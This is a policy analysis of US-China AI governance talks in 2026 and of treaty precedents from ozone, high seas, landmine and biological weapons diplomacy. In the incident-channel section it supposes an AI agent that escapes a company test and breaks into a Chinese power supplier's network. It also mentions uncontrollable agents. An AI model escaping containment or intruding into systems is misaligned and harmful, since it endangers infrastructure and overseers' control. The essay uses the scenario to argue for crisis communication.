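Donald Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). AI was a small part of the public results. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* reports that technology was lightly discussed and missing from both governments' accounts of the meeting. Trump did confirm that AI "guardrails" and Nvidia's H200 chips were on the agenda. The Next Web read his confirmation as a signal about procedure more than a policy.

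Days later Beijing confirmed that the two countries would hold a formal dialogue. The South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) identified a shared worry that terrorists and criminal gangs will misuse AI.

The first session took place in September, during the eighth round of trade talks. China's commerce ministry announced it (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Holding the AI talks alongside the trade talks gave them senior negotiators and a place in a regular series of meetings. It also tied them to tariffs and chip controls, so a dispute over either could delay the safety discussions.

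### Two accounts of the Washington summit

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and each government then published its own list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version, and Mint's *US-China AI hotline* adds a foreign ministry statement on terminology.

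| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Their task | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish one | Agreed to establish one |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

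The two lists differ only in the name, and both require little. The two countries would not draft rules in a dialogue to "exchange views", and they had agreed to establish the channel but had not yet done so.

The dispute over the name is mostly about Trump's preferred wording, since his administration now uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But the name could cause problems if officials have to decide which incidents the channel covers, because many researchers reserve the term for systems far more capable than people.

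The leaders differ more over the purpose of the talks. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and that China did too, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. Xi spoke of a responsibility to keep AI under human control. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reported that his foreign ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, later called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global governance of AI and wanted the UN at the centre of it. The Trump administration does not want the UN in that role, and voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel.

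The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Analysts cited in the article saw no major breakthrough, but thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

### Does the incident channel work yet?

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Californian company and breaks into the network of a Chinese electricity supplier. Engineers in China see an intrusion from American addresses and may take it for an attack by the US government. If the American side called quickly, it could explain that a test went wrong, list the addresses involved and promise to shut the agent down. Without that call, Chinese officials might retaliate against the US government, which did not know the agent existed.

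For the call to happen, the company has to notice the escape and tell Washington, and officials there have to decide the incident is serious enough to pass on. Someone with authority in Beijing then has to answer and believe what they hear. Each government will also worry about giving too much away, since explaining how the agent got in may reveal a weakness the other side could use.

Neither the American nor the Chinese announcement settled these points. InfoCom (2026), a Greek technology site, noted in late September that the White House had not said when the channel would start, and that nobody had specified which incidents would justify using it or what each side would share. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads on the subject for Washington, had suggested topics for the wider dialogue, including agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities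 to non-state groups.

Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, discussed an emergency mechanism in September, but by mid-November it had "yet to become operational" (VOA, 2026, citing Reuters). In the meantime, senior officials were mostly contacting one another directly. That may be enough when the right people know each other and can be reached, but it is a poor arrangement for an incident in the middle of the night. Neither government's account of the Shenzhen meeting mentioned a launch, so as of early December 2026 there is no public evidence that the channel works.

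### What did they agree in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit in Shenzhen. Bessent had said the previous week that the two sides would use the meeting to work out how to warn each other about safety problems and share methods for testing advanced systems. The first accounts of the meeting reported no result on either.

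The claim about military AI comes from Bessent, who told CNBC on 20 November that the leaders had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also said in the interview that AI should not be autonomous "for major military actions".

The first rule would apply when a drone picks out a single truck, but the second might not, because destroying one truck is hardly a major action. Bessent also did not define "involved", and delegates at the Geneva weapons talks have argued over words like that for years.

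Trump told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026). He also told Fox News that both men wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These statements are hard to reconcile with *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (Euronews, 2026), published on the day they met, unless he objects to global rules but not to bilateral ones.

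China's published account is more cautious. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries "should strengthen communication and coordination" against AI's safety risks and ensure that it stays under human control. The account doesn't mention military decisions. It does record an agreement to draw up an action plan for relations in general, so China was willing to list agreed points. Only the American side's word therefore supports the military understanding, though the omission doesn't prove that Xi refused, since governments leave things out of these accounts for many reasons.

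Neither government has published a text of the understanding. As of 20 November, the United States had not released its own account of the talks, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Eight days later, Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. The leaders did sign a declaration with Vladimir Putin that day on strategic stability, security and energy, according to Realitatea's *Trump spune că Putin a refuzat invitația* (2026), but the Romanian report does not list AI among the declaration's subjects.

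American domestic policy does not clarify the understanding. In September the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Frudd reports that two Senate bills to preserve human judgement in the use of military AI had not passed. In Geneva, within hours of Bessent's interview, the United States was resisting a treaty mandate on autonomous weapons.

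As of early December, Trump and Xi had yet to hold their fourth meeting, which was due at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump said Xi would attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). AI will have to compete with unresolved tariff issues, and Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the Americans were trimming the summit's agenda.

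### Pax Silica and the San Francisco Declaration

While the United States talks to China, it is also building a coalition to reduce dependence on it. The State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure supplies of critical minerals, semiconductors and AI infrastructure. Japan, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and Israel signed the founding declaration with the United States. The State Department said at the time that it wanted to reduce "coercive dependencies", meaning reliance on suppliers that could use their position to pressure other countries, and that it did not aim to isolate anyone.

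On 15 November 2026, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity. Its ten initial signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States.

According to VOA, the declaration covers sensitive technology, including the materials, software and knowledge that go into it. The signatories promise to work together against the theft or smuggling of AI technology that could endanger national security. The declaration also covers critical infrastructure, such as the ports, power supplies and computer networks that AI supply chains need.

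So the declaration is much more about who can obtain AI technology than about whether a model is safe. A government could follow it fully while its developers release models that no outsider has tested. Better security helps somewhat with safety, because a thief who copies a model can remove its safeguards. But it does nothing about a model that is dangerous in the hands of the company that made it. Six of the ten signatories also belong to the international network of AI institutes, where they can already work on testing.

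It has gaps even as a supply-chain group. The first ten signatories do not include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, or the Netherlands, home of the company that makes the machines that print them.

Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for China's foreign ministry, responded that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

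China's own grouping is the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, according to The AI Track's *China Proposes International AI Cooperation Organization To Counter US Deregulation*. He wanted it to coordinate the development and regulation of AI and the sharing of open-source technology.

In mid-July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish WAICO, with its headquarters in China, according to the Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026). The founders include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, as well as ten African and twelve Asian countries, according to Reuters figures in the Washington Examiner's *China’s AI strength is growing as America stunts our own*. India, the United States, the United Kingdom and the EU are not among the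 founders.

Founding agreements of this kind usually need ratification, so the signatures alone don't show that WAICO legally exists yet. In September, Caixin Global's *The Asymmetric Fracture of Global AI* (2026) concluded that neither WAICO nor Pax Silica was a settled bloc.

Li proposed WAICO about five months before Pax Silica began, so the dates do not support the view that it is China's answer to Pax Silica. Some in Washington hold that view, according to the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing. WAICO is also aimed at different countries, those with few data centres and no chip industry. They have little to offer a supply-chain alliance but may want training and free models.

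WAICO may address AI safety more directly than Pax Silica does. In July Xi made safety one of the four themes of his speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and called for early warnings and emergency response. The conference chair's statement called for cooperation against misuse by terrorists and criminal networks. But the speech and statement only accompanied WAICO's launch, and neither commits its members to testing any models.

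Governments may find it hard to belong to both camps. Caixin Global reports that Washington has warned signatories of its AI Opportunity Statement that "to be part of everything is to be part of nothing". If Washington acts on that warning, a country such as Brazil might have to choose between American technology and a seat in a Chinese-led organisation before either side has offered it any protection from dangerous models.

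The United States and China can still endorse the same text when it is mild enough. On 2 September the G20's innovation ministers, including China's, issued a consensus statement on emerging technologies, which backed pro-innovation policy and workforce development.

### Should the two powers go first?

If Washington and Beijing agreed that developers must report an escaped agent within a day, the rule would apply to most frontier companies at once, and other governments could adopt it later. A hundred other governments that agreed on the same rule could apply it to those companies only through their own markets, as the EU does. This is the main reason to think a bilateral deal has to come before any wider treaty.

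Brookings' *Can the US and China cooperate on AI* (2026) argues that the United States and China can work together against criminals and terrorists without giving up their technological competition. It proposes non-binding safety guidelines, limited sharing of intelligence on threats and an emergency line. In *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, from Stanford's DigiChina forum, one contributor sees a real incentive for China to support a protocol on misuse and crisis communication, but expects China to speed up its work on AI agents as well.

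Cooperation would be easier if both governments saw AI as a lasting condition rather than a race to be won. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* suggests that China roughly sees it this way. Trump sees it as a race and said after Shenzhen that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent argued that the best defence against Chinese models was for American laboratories to stay ahead. The race is close enough to make both sides nervous. In March 2026 the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 per cent, according to Stanford figures in Euronews' *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (2026).

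Critics of a deal between the United States and China object that it would shut out other countries. How much this matters depends on what the deal covers. Kenya, for example, loses nothing if the two governments can warn each other about a runaway AI agent, and would probably welcome this. Exclusion matters more for rules on how to test models or which countries may use the best ones, because the two governments could write terms that suit their own companies and leave other countries to accept them.

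The other objection is that such a deal would last only as long as the leaders' goodwill, and the record is not encouraging. Trump, who has about two years left in office, told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge of things", according to The Straits Times. The 2024 Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and William Yang of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-prevention organisation, expects a more confrontational period once the new Congress sits.

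That objection is more about how these two governments made their deals than about how many countries took part. A private understanding can lapse without anyone noticing, whereas a treaty, or even a published memorandum with named offices and deadlines, would give the next president something to keep or openly abandon. Trump and Xi have so far left their successors very few such documents on AI.

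The case for the United States and China reaching a deal first also assumes that a wider treaty would follow. China at least claims to want one, through the UN. The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI altogether, so under its present policy a deal between the two countries would not lead to a wider treaty. Other governments therefore have little to gain by waiting for a US-China deal before they start work on their own.

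## Four precedents outside AI

Other fields give governments some idea of how long a treaty takes and what can stop one. In each of the four cases below, states moved from discussing a problem to drafting binding rules, and in three of them they finished.

| Case | Talks began | Decision to draft binding rules | Text adopted | In force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone (Montreal Protocol) | 1982 | March 1985 | September 1987 | January 1989 |
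| High seas biodiversity | 2006 | June 2015 | June 2023 | January 2026 |
| Landmines | 1995 | October 1996 | September 1997 | March 1999 |
| Biological weapons | 1992 | September 1994 | Never | Never |

The landmine treaty took eleven months from the decision to pursue it to a finished text, and the high seas treaty took eight years. Frontier AI developers release new models several times a year, so even the landmine treaty was slow by comparison.

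### Ozone: a treaty first, limits later

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once standard chemicals in refrigerators, aerosol cans and plastic foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that CFCs would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that shields the ground from ultraviolet light. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) later convened a working group to write a convention on protecting the ozone layer. In May 1984 UNEP's Governing Council told the group to complete the convention as far as possible and to keep working on a possible protocol on CFCs, according to UNEP's *Final Report of the Ad-Hoc Working Group of Legal and Technical Experts* (1985). The group could therefore finish the convention, which was the easier text, while it continued to work on the protocol.

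The protocol was harder to agree on because each side proposed what it had already done at home. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries had restricted aerosols and wanted others to do so, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. On 22 March 1985, governments in Vienna adopted the convention, which set no limits, and a separate resolution to keep drafting a CFC protocol and aim for a conference in 1987 (UNEP, *Vienna Convention Final Act*, 1985). Japan declared that a decision on whether to continue this work should wait for a scientific committee's results, and that each country should decide for itself how to control emissions, but it did not stop the work (UNEP, 1985).

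Two months later British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. The news alarmed the public, but nobody had yet proved that CFCs were the cause, and the strongest measurements came only after governments had signed the protocol. The preamble therefore calls the controls "precautionary measures". Negotiators did have a good way to measure what they wanted to limit. They multiplied the tonnage of each chemical by an estimate of how much ozone it destroys, so a tonne of CFC-113 counted as 0.8 tonnes. Rules on AI have no equally good measure, and the EU's computing-power threshold may cover too many models within a few years.

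Industry also came to accept limits. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, supported international controls from 1986 and said that substitutes could be ready within several years if regulation created a market for them. American producers expected rules at home and preferred ones that would also bind their European competitors. Companies that lost CFC sales could hope to sell the replacements. An AI developer that has to hold back a dangerous model has no comparable substitute to sell, because customers may want the same abilities that make the model dangerous.

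The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) froze each party's consumption of the main CFCs at its 1986 level from mid-1989. Consumption could not exceed 80 per cent of that level from July 1993, or 50 per cent from July 1998. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals could delay these steps by ten years.

Its drafters also allowed for the limits to change as knowledge improved. Expert panels would review the science and the available technology at least every four years, starting in 1990. If consensus failed, the parties could tighten the limits by a two-thirds vote, provided that the majority represented at least half of the parties' total consumption. Such a decision bound all parties, including those outvoted, without ratification. The 50 per cent cut would stand unless the parties voted to cancel it, which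 was harder because the two-thirds majority also had to represent two thirds of consumption. In 1990 the parties went further and agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000.

This procedure is probably the most useful part of the four cases for a fast-moving technology. A treaty on frontier AI could put its testing thresholds in an annex and let the parties adjust them by vote. But governments accepted binding votes on CFCs when they already knew which chemicals the votes would cover, and they might be less willing to accept them for models that nobody has built yet.

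### The trade ban and the two-thirds clause

A country that stayed out of the Montreal Protocol could have gone on making CFCs and taken customers from the countries that joined. Article 4 made this less attractive by requiring parties to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-parties within a year of the treaty's entry into force. Parties were later to ban imports of products containing those chemicals, such as refrigerators, from non-parties as well, although a party could opt out by objecting to the list of products.

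The protocol also discouraged exports to non-parties. A party's consumption was normally its production plus imports, minus exports, so a country that made 100 tonnes and exported 20 had consumed 80. From 1993, parties could no longer subtract exports to non-parties. If the 20 tonnes went to a non-party, the exporter had to report consumption of 100. Developing countries using the ten-year delay could not export to non-parties at all. A non-party could be exempted from the import bans if the parties found that it was observing the limits and the trade rules and had reported its data. The trade rules therefore mainly put pressure on governments to control CFCs, whether or not they signed.

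Trade limits would be harder to apply to AI. Customs officers can stop a shipment of refrigerators or chips, but a company can send a trained model abroad over the internet. Governments could restrict sales of chips and rented computing power to non-parties, which would affect future models much more than existing ones.

The protocol also had a weighted entry-into-force clause, Article 16, which required at least eleven ratifications from states or regional organisations that together accounted for at least two thirds of estimated global consumption in 1986. This assured early ratifiers that their duties would begin only when most of the world's consumption was covered. Otherwise, a few small consumers could have brought the protocol into force and cut their own use while the large ones carried on. The protocol met both conditions in time to take effect on 1 January 1989, less than sixteen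 months after its adoption.

The weighting also meant that countries that together accounted for more than a third of consumption could have prevented the protocol from taking effect. This risk was acceptable in 1987 because the main consumers had negotiated the text and wanted it.

Negotiators could copy the clause for an AI treaty, with computing power as the measure. According to the UN scientific panel, the United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters and China has 15 per cent. The treaty could not enter into force without the United States, but the United States and any ten other countries could bring it into force without China. To make China's ratification necessary too, negotiators would have to set the threshold above 85 per cent or, perhaps more simply, name both countries in the clause.

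A fixed base year also suits chemicals better than computing. A country's CFC factories in 1986 were a fair guide to its production in 1989, but three years of investment in data centres could considerably change countries' shares of computing capacity. A clause based on 2026 figures might leave out a country that had become a leading developer by the time the treaty took effect.

### High seas: nine years before drafting began

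No country has jurisdiction over the high seas, which make up roughly two thirds of the ocean. In 2004 the UN General Assembly created a working group to study how to conserve marine life there and use it sustainably. The group met from 2006 to 2015 and could recommend a treaty but not negotiate one.

For the first five years its members wanted different things. The EU mainly wanted protected areas and assessments of the environmental effects of new activities. The developing countries of the Group of 77 and China wanted a share of the benefits from marine genetic resources. They argued that if a company with a research ship turned a deep-sea microbe into a profitable medicine, countries without research ships should gain something too. The United States, Russia and Japan were among those that doubted whether a new treaty was necessary.

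In 2011 the working group agreed to treat four subjects "together and as a whole":

- marine genetic resources, including how to share the benefits
- protected areas and similar measures
- environmental impact assessments
- training and technology for developing countries

Under the package deal, the EU could not get protected areas first and leave benefit-sharing for later, and the developing countries could not do the reverse. With both blocs supporting a single process, the doubters became a fairly small minority. The drawback was that negotiators could not finish any subject until they had finished all four.

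World leaders meeting in Rio de Janeiro in 2012 promised a decision on a treaty before September 2015. The General Assembly made that decision in June 2015, resolving to develop a legally binding instrument under the Law of the Sea Convention. The resolution changed the mandate from study to drafting. Because it also settled the legal form at the start, delegates did not have to keep arguing about whether the result would be binding.

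A preparatory committee then spent two years on recommendations for the text. An intergovernmental conference led by the Singaporean ambassador Rena Lee took them up (Ackerson, 2026, *Governing the Unowned Ocean*). It first met in 2018. Delegates had to seek consensus but could hold a two-thirds vote if they failed, so a single government could delay the treaty but not block it. The conference adopted the agreement without a vote on 19 June 2023, although Russia dissociated itself from the consensus.

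The UN high seas treaty, known as the BBNJ Agreement, needed sixty ratifications, each counted equally whether or not the country had a coastline or a deep-sea fishing fleet. Morocco and Sierra Leone took it past sixty in September 2025 (Mishra, *UN ‘high seas’ treaty clears ratification threshold*, 2025). It entered into force 120 days later, on 17 January 2026, with 83 parties and 145 signatories (IISD, *BBNJ Agreement Enters into Force*, 2026). China and Japan were among the countries that had ratified by then, while the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia had only signed (Particle.news, *UN High Seas Treaty Takes Effect*).

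This is the most encouraging precedent for the UN's new AI bodies, because a forum without power to negotiate eventually led to a treaty. The split at the Geneva Dialogue between capacity-building and safety also resembled the split in this case, and a package deal could include commitments on both, each conditional on the other.

But the high seas talks took place when few companies were making money from marine genetic resources. Governments were mostly dividing future profits, and no large industry had yet built its business on the existing rules. AI developers already earn billions, and their governments see them as strategic assets.

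The other problem is that the treaty took effect twenty years after the working group first met. The ocean changed in that time, but the term "marine protected area" meant much the same in 2023 as it had in 2006. At that pace, a treaty that grew out of the first Dialogue in July 2026 would take effect in 2046, and its drafters would have to redefine frontier AI many times.

### Landmines: a second forum

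Anti-personnel mines explode when someone steps on or near them, and they can kill or maim farmers and children decades after a war. The parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), who decide by consensus, tried to strengthen its rules on mines at a review conference. They failed to agree in Vienna in September 1995 (The Canadian Encyclopedia, *Anti-Personnel Mines around the World*). In May 1996, they finished in Geneva with an amended protocol that fell far short of a ban, although more than forty states already supported one.

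As the Geneva conference closed, Canada announced that it would host a meeting of those states. *An international ban on anti-personnel mines* (Maslen and Herby, 1998) gives the fullest account of what followed. Maslen and Herby took part in the later negotiations for the Red Cross and openly favour the ban. Fifty governments attended the Ottawa meeting as full participants from 3 to 5 October 1996. In his closing speech, the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised them by inviting every government to return before the end of 1997 to sign a treaty.

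Axworthy had no mandate from the UN or the CCW, but other governments made his deadline credible by acting on it. Austria circulated a first draft within weeks, and the UN General Assembly supported a binding ban in December by 157 votes to none, with ten abstentions. Austria remained responsible for the draft and revised it after each round of comments, while Germany and Belgium hosted meetings.

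In June 1997, 156 states attended a conference in Brussels, and 97 of them signed a declaration setting out the essential elements of a ban on anti-personnel mines. Only states that supported the declaration could vote at the final negotiation in Oslo that September, so a government had to accept the treaty's purpose before it could vote on the details. Other states could attend as observers. If the voting states could not reach consensus, two thirds of them could decide.

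These rules allowed delegates to refuse the United States. It asked for an exception for Korea, where mines were part of the defence against the North, and another for anti-personnel mines packaged with anti-vehicle mines. Delegates discussed the Korean exception at length and rejected it. They also considered letting any state delay its obligations for a set period, but dropped the idea when it became clear that it would not bring the United States in early. In a consensus forum, the United States could have held up the treaty until the others gave way.

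Verification could also have stopped the talks. Some governments wanted inspections like those in arms control treaties, while others thought the ban was mainly humanitarian and that inspections might discourage states from joining. The Red Cross argued for as much verification as possible but urged governments not to delay the ban over it. The treaty requires annual reports and provides for fact-finding missions. Parties had to destroy their stockpiles within four years and clear mined land within ten, with extensions for badly affected countries.

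The conference was scheduled for three weeks but finished early. In December, 121 governments signed the treaty, according to Maslen and Herby (The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Ottawa Treaty* gives 122). It entered into force on 1 March 1999, after forty ratifications.

### The states that stayed out

The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and both Koreas never joined the ban. They include the countries with the largest stockpiles, so the treaty's effect on non-parties matters a lot.

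The evidence on the mine ban's effect is mixed. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines has almost disappeared, including among states that never joined the treaty, and the United States has hardly used them since the 1991 Gulf War. But the United States suspended exports in 1992, five years before the treaty, so the treaty cannot have caused the suspension, though it may have made it harder to reverse.

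The restraint did not last once mines seemed useful again. Russia has laid them on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022. In November 2024 the United States agreed to supply some to Ukraine, which is a party to the ban. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving, all citing the threat from Russia. The treaty lets a party withdraw six months after giving notice, but a party that is at war when the six months end must stay until the war is over. A government that fears a war can therefore still leave if it gives notice early enough.

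Maslen and Herby noted that two major powers voted in 1899 against banning dum-dum bullets, which expand inside the body, and that a number of states took decades to ratify the 1925 protocol on gas warfare. Most states nevertheless observed both rules. The landmine ban may yet follow the same path, but for now a powerful state outside the treaty has changed the behaviour of some parties more than they have changed its behaviour.

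A treaty among willing states made sense for mines because each member gained something even if others stayed out. When Mozambique clears a minefield, its farmers are safer whatever Russia does. But if Mozambique and a hundred other countries without frontier developers banned the release of untested models, their citizens would still be exposed to models from countries that had not joined. Mines were also cheap and of limited military value to most signatories, and few companies depended on them, whereas a frontier model is one of its developer's most valuable products.

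### Biological weapons: from study to rejection

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans an entire class of weapons but has no inspectors to check compliance. When its parties tried in 1991 to agree on negotiations to change this, the United States blocked them and accepted only a technical study, according to *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004). The resulting group of experts could "identify and examine potential verification measures from a scientific and technical standpoint" but not decide whether to adopt them.

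The Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts met four times between March 1992 and September 1993. Its *Report* (1993) covers 21 measures, from monitoring scientific publications to taking samples inside laboratories. The group found that no single measure could reliably show whether a country was breaking the convention, but that some could help, particularly in combination.

The experts had to adopt their report by consensus, but an unusual clause in their mandate required a conference to examine the report if a majority of the parties asked for one. No single state could therefore stop the process after the study. A majority did ask, and 79 parties met in Geneva from 19 to 30 September 1994 (BWC Special Conference, *Draft Final Report*, 1994). By then President Clinton had reversed the American position and wanted a mandate to draft a binding protocol, according to the Federation of American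 Scientists (FAS).

The conference created a new Ad Hoc Group with a mandate to draft proposals "to be included, as appropriate, in a legally binding instrument" (quoted in Dando and Whitby, 2025). Like the high seas talks, the group began with a package, which gave Western countries measures to promote compliance, Russia definitions of key terms, and developing countries a commitment to work on trade and scientific cooperation.

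Most supporters of marine protected areas could accept sharing the profits from marine microbes, but Ward, deputy head of the American delegation until February 2001, thought that two parts of the biological package would damage the convention. In his account, Russia wanted definitions and threshold quantities that could shield an illegal weapons programme from challenge, while Iran, China, India and Pakistan wanted to use the protocol to weaken national controls on exports of biological equipment. His view of their motives is partisan, but the documents he cites contain the proposals.

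Drafting started in 1995. By the spring of 2001, the working text ran to 343 pages and had many brackets. The Hungarian chair, Tibor Tóth, replaced it with a 218-page compromise. Countries would declare certain facilities, accept visits, and face investigations if another party suspected a violation.

### Why the United States refused

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the Ad Hoc Group that his government could not support the protocol. He said redrafting would not help, because "no modification" of the protocol's methods of checking compliance "would allow them to achieve their objectives". *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol* (USINFO, 2001) gives several reasons.

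The main objection was that inspections would not find weapons. The drafters had borrowed from the chemical weapons treaty, which works partly because the key ingredients come from a limited number of recognisable chemical plants, but almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work. Mahley said that the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of potentially relevant sites. Countries would declare only some of their sites, and inspectors would visit only some of those. Most visits would take place in countries with large biotechnology industries, which were the least likely to have secret programmes.

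He also thought the visits would do harm. An inspector might learn commercially valuable details from the layout of a production line, and a company that hid its equipment could attract unfounded suspicion. The United States had the largest declared biodefence programme, so it believed it had the most secrets to lose.

Finally, Mahley objected to demands that parties dissolve their export control groups, and doubted that the US Senate would approve the text.

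His concern about commercial secrets was reasonable, but there was some evidence against it. The 1993 experts' report described two trial inspections, one by the Netherlands and Canada at a large vaccine facility and another at a British pharmaceutical plant. The countries involved reported that access had not compromised commercial confidentiality. But two trials by friendly governments could hardly settle the matter, and they did not test whether inspectors would catch a country that was hiding something.

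### Who was responsible?

In the days before Mahley spoke, more than fifty of the roughly fifty-five states active in the talks had endorsed Tóth's text as a basis for agreement. Mahley's refusal ended the negotiation, and many governments blamed the United States.

Ward argues that the protocol would have failed anyway. On 4 May a group including China, Iran and Pakistan had called for a return to the old bracketed text. Russia and China wanted to remove investigations of suspicious disease outbreaks, which could have covered events like the 1979 anthrax outbreak near a secret Soviet weapons plant. Because the group worked by consensus, any of these governments could have blocked agreement.

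The talks could have failed even if the United States had stayed, but Ward is too confident in calling failure inevitable. He himself notes that chairs had broken similar deadlocks over chemical weapons and nuclear tests by proposing compromise texts, after which critics won some concessions and a treaty followed. The United States left before the last week of talks, so nobody can know which objections would have survived it. American officials had also spent years divided over how ambitious the protocol should be, which made it difficult for them to lead other countries towards any agreement.

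In December 2001, on the last afternoon of a review conference, the United States proposed ending the Ad Hoc Group's mandate. The parties could not agree and suspended the conference, according to the Acronym Institute, a British disarmament organisation. The group has not met since August 2001, but its mandate still exists.

### The closest comparison with AI

This failure is the most relevant of the four cases because biotechnology in the 1990s, like AI now, was a fast-moving commercial field. The same equipment can make a vaccine or a weapon, much as a model that finds software flaws can help defenders or attackers. Companies had secrets to protect, and the country with the largest industry had the most to lose from inspections.

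Frontier AI is easier to verify in one respect. Ward points out that equipment in a single room could produce enough germs for a devastating attack, whereas training a frontier model takes a very large data centre and a great deal of electricity. Inspectors would have hundreds of important sites to watch instead of tens of thousands. This advantage mostly disappears after training, because a copy of the finished model can run on far less hardware. An agreement that relied on inspecting data centres would therefore be better at checking who develops frontier models than who uses them.

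The parties returned to verification in 2022, when they created a working group to strengthen the convention. Its draft report says that the new group does not replace the 1994 mandate (BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025)). By late August 2026 delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 per cent of the text and had five working days left, in a final session due in December (CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026)). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process "risks imploding". A few delegates have begun to wonder privately whether another forum would work better.

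## Draft agreements for frontier AI

The biological weapons talks collapsed over a 218-page text. As of early December 2026, governments have no comparable text for frontier AI and do not appear to be negotiating one, at least in public. Campaigners, company employees and some heads of government have asked for work to begin, and a few researchers have drafted a treaty themselves.

### Three calls to begin

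Supporters of the 2025 Global Call for AI Red Lines warn that advanced AI may soon become very hard to control, and they want binding international rules. Datamation's *Over 200 Leaders Urge Immediate Global AI Rules to Prevent Crisis* describes the demand for binding rules as the main difference from earlier appeals, and notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had not signed. The French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA), The Future Society, and a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley ran the campaign. Its press release lists the writer Yuval Noah Harari and the OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba among the signatories.

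The campaign did not endorse any particular red line. According to CoinGeek, its examples included bans on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, on weapons that kill without meaningful human control, on mass surveillance and on the uncontrolled release of AI agents built for cyberattacks. Leaving the list open probably helped attract signatures, but governments would have to agree on which red lines to include before they could write a treaty.

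In the "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. This time Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to Business Standard's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, the signatories wanted governments to be ready to slow AI development in case AI systems start to improve their successors faster than people can manage, but they did not ask for a pause.

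They disagreed about how to use such a brake. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes a Google employee who thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted the companies to design the tools voluntarily before the government stepped in.

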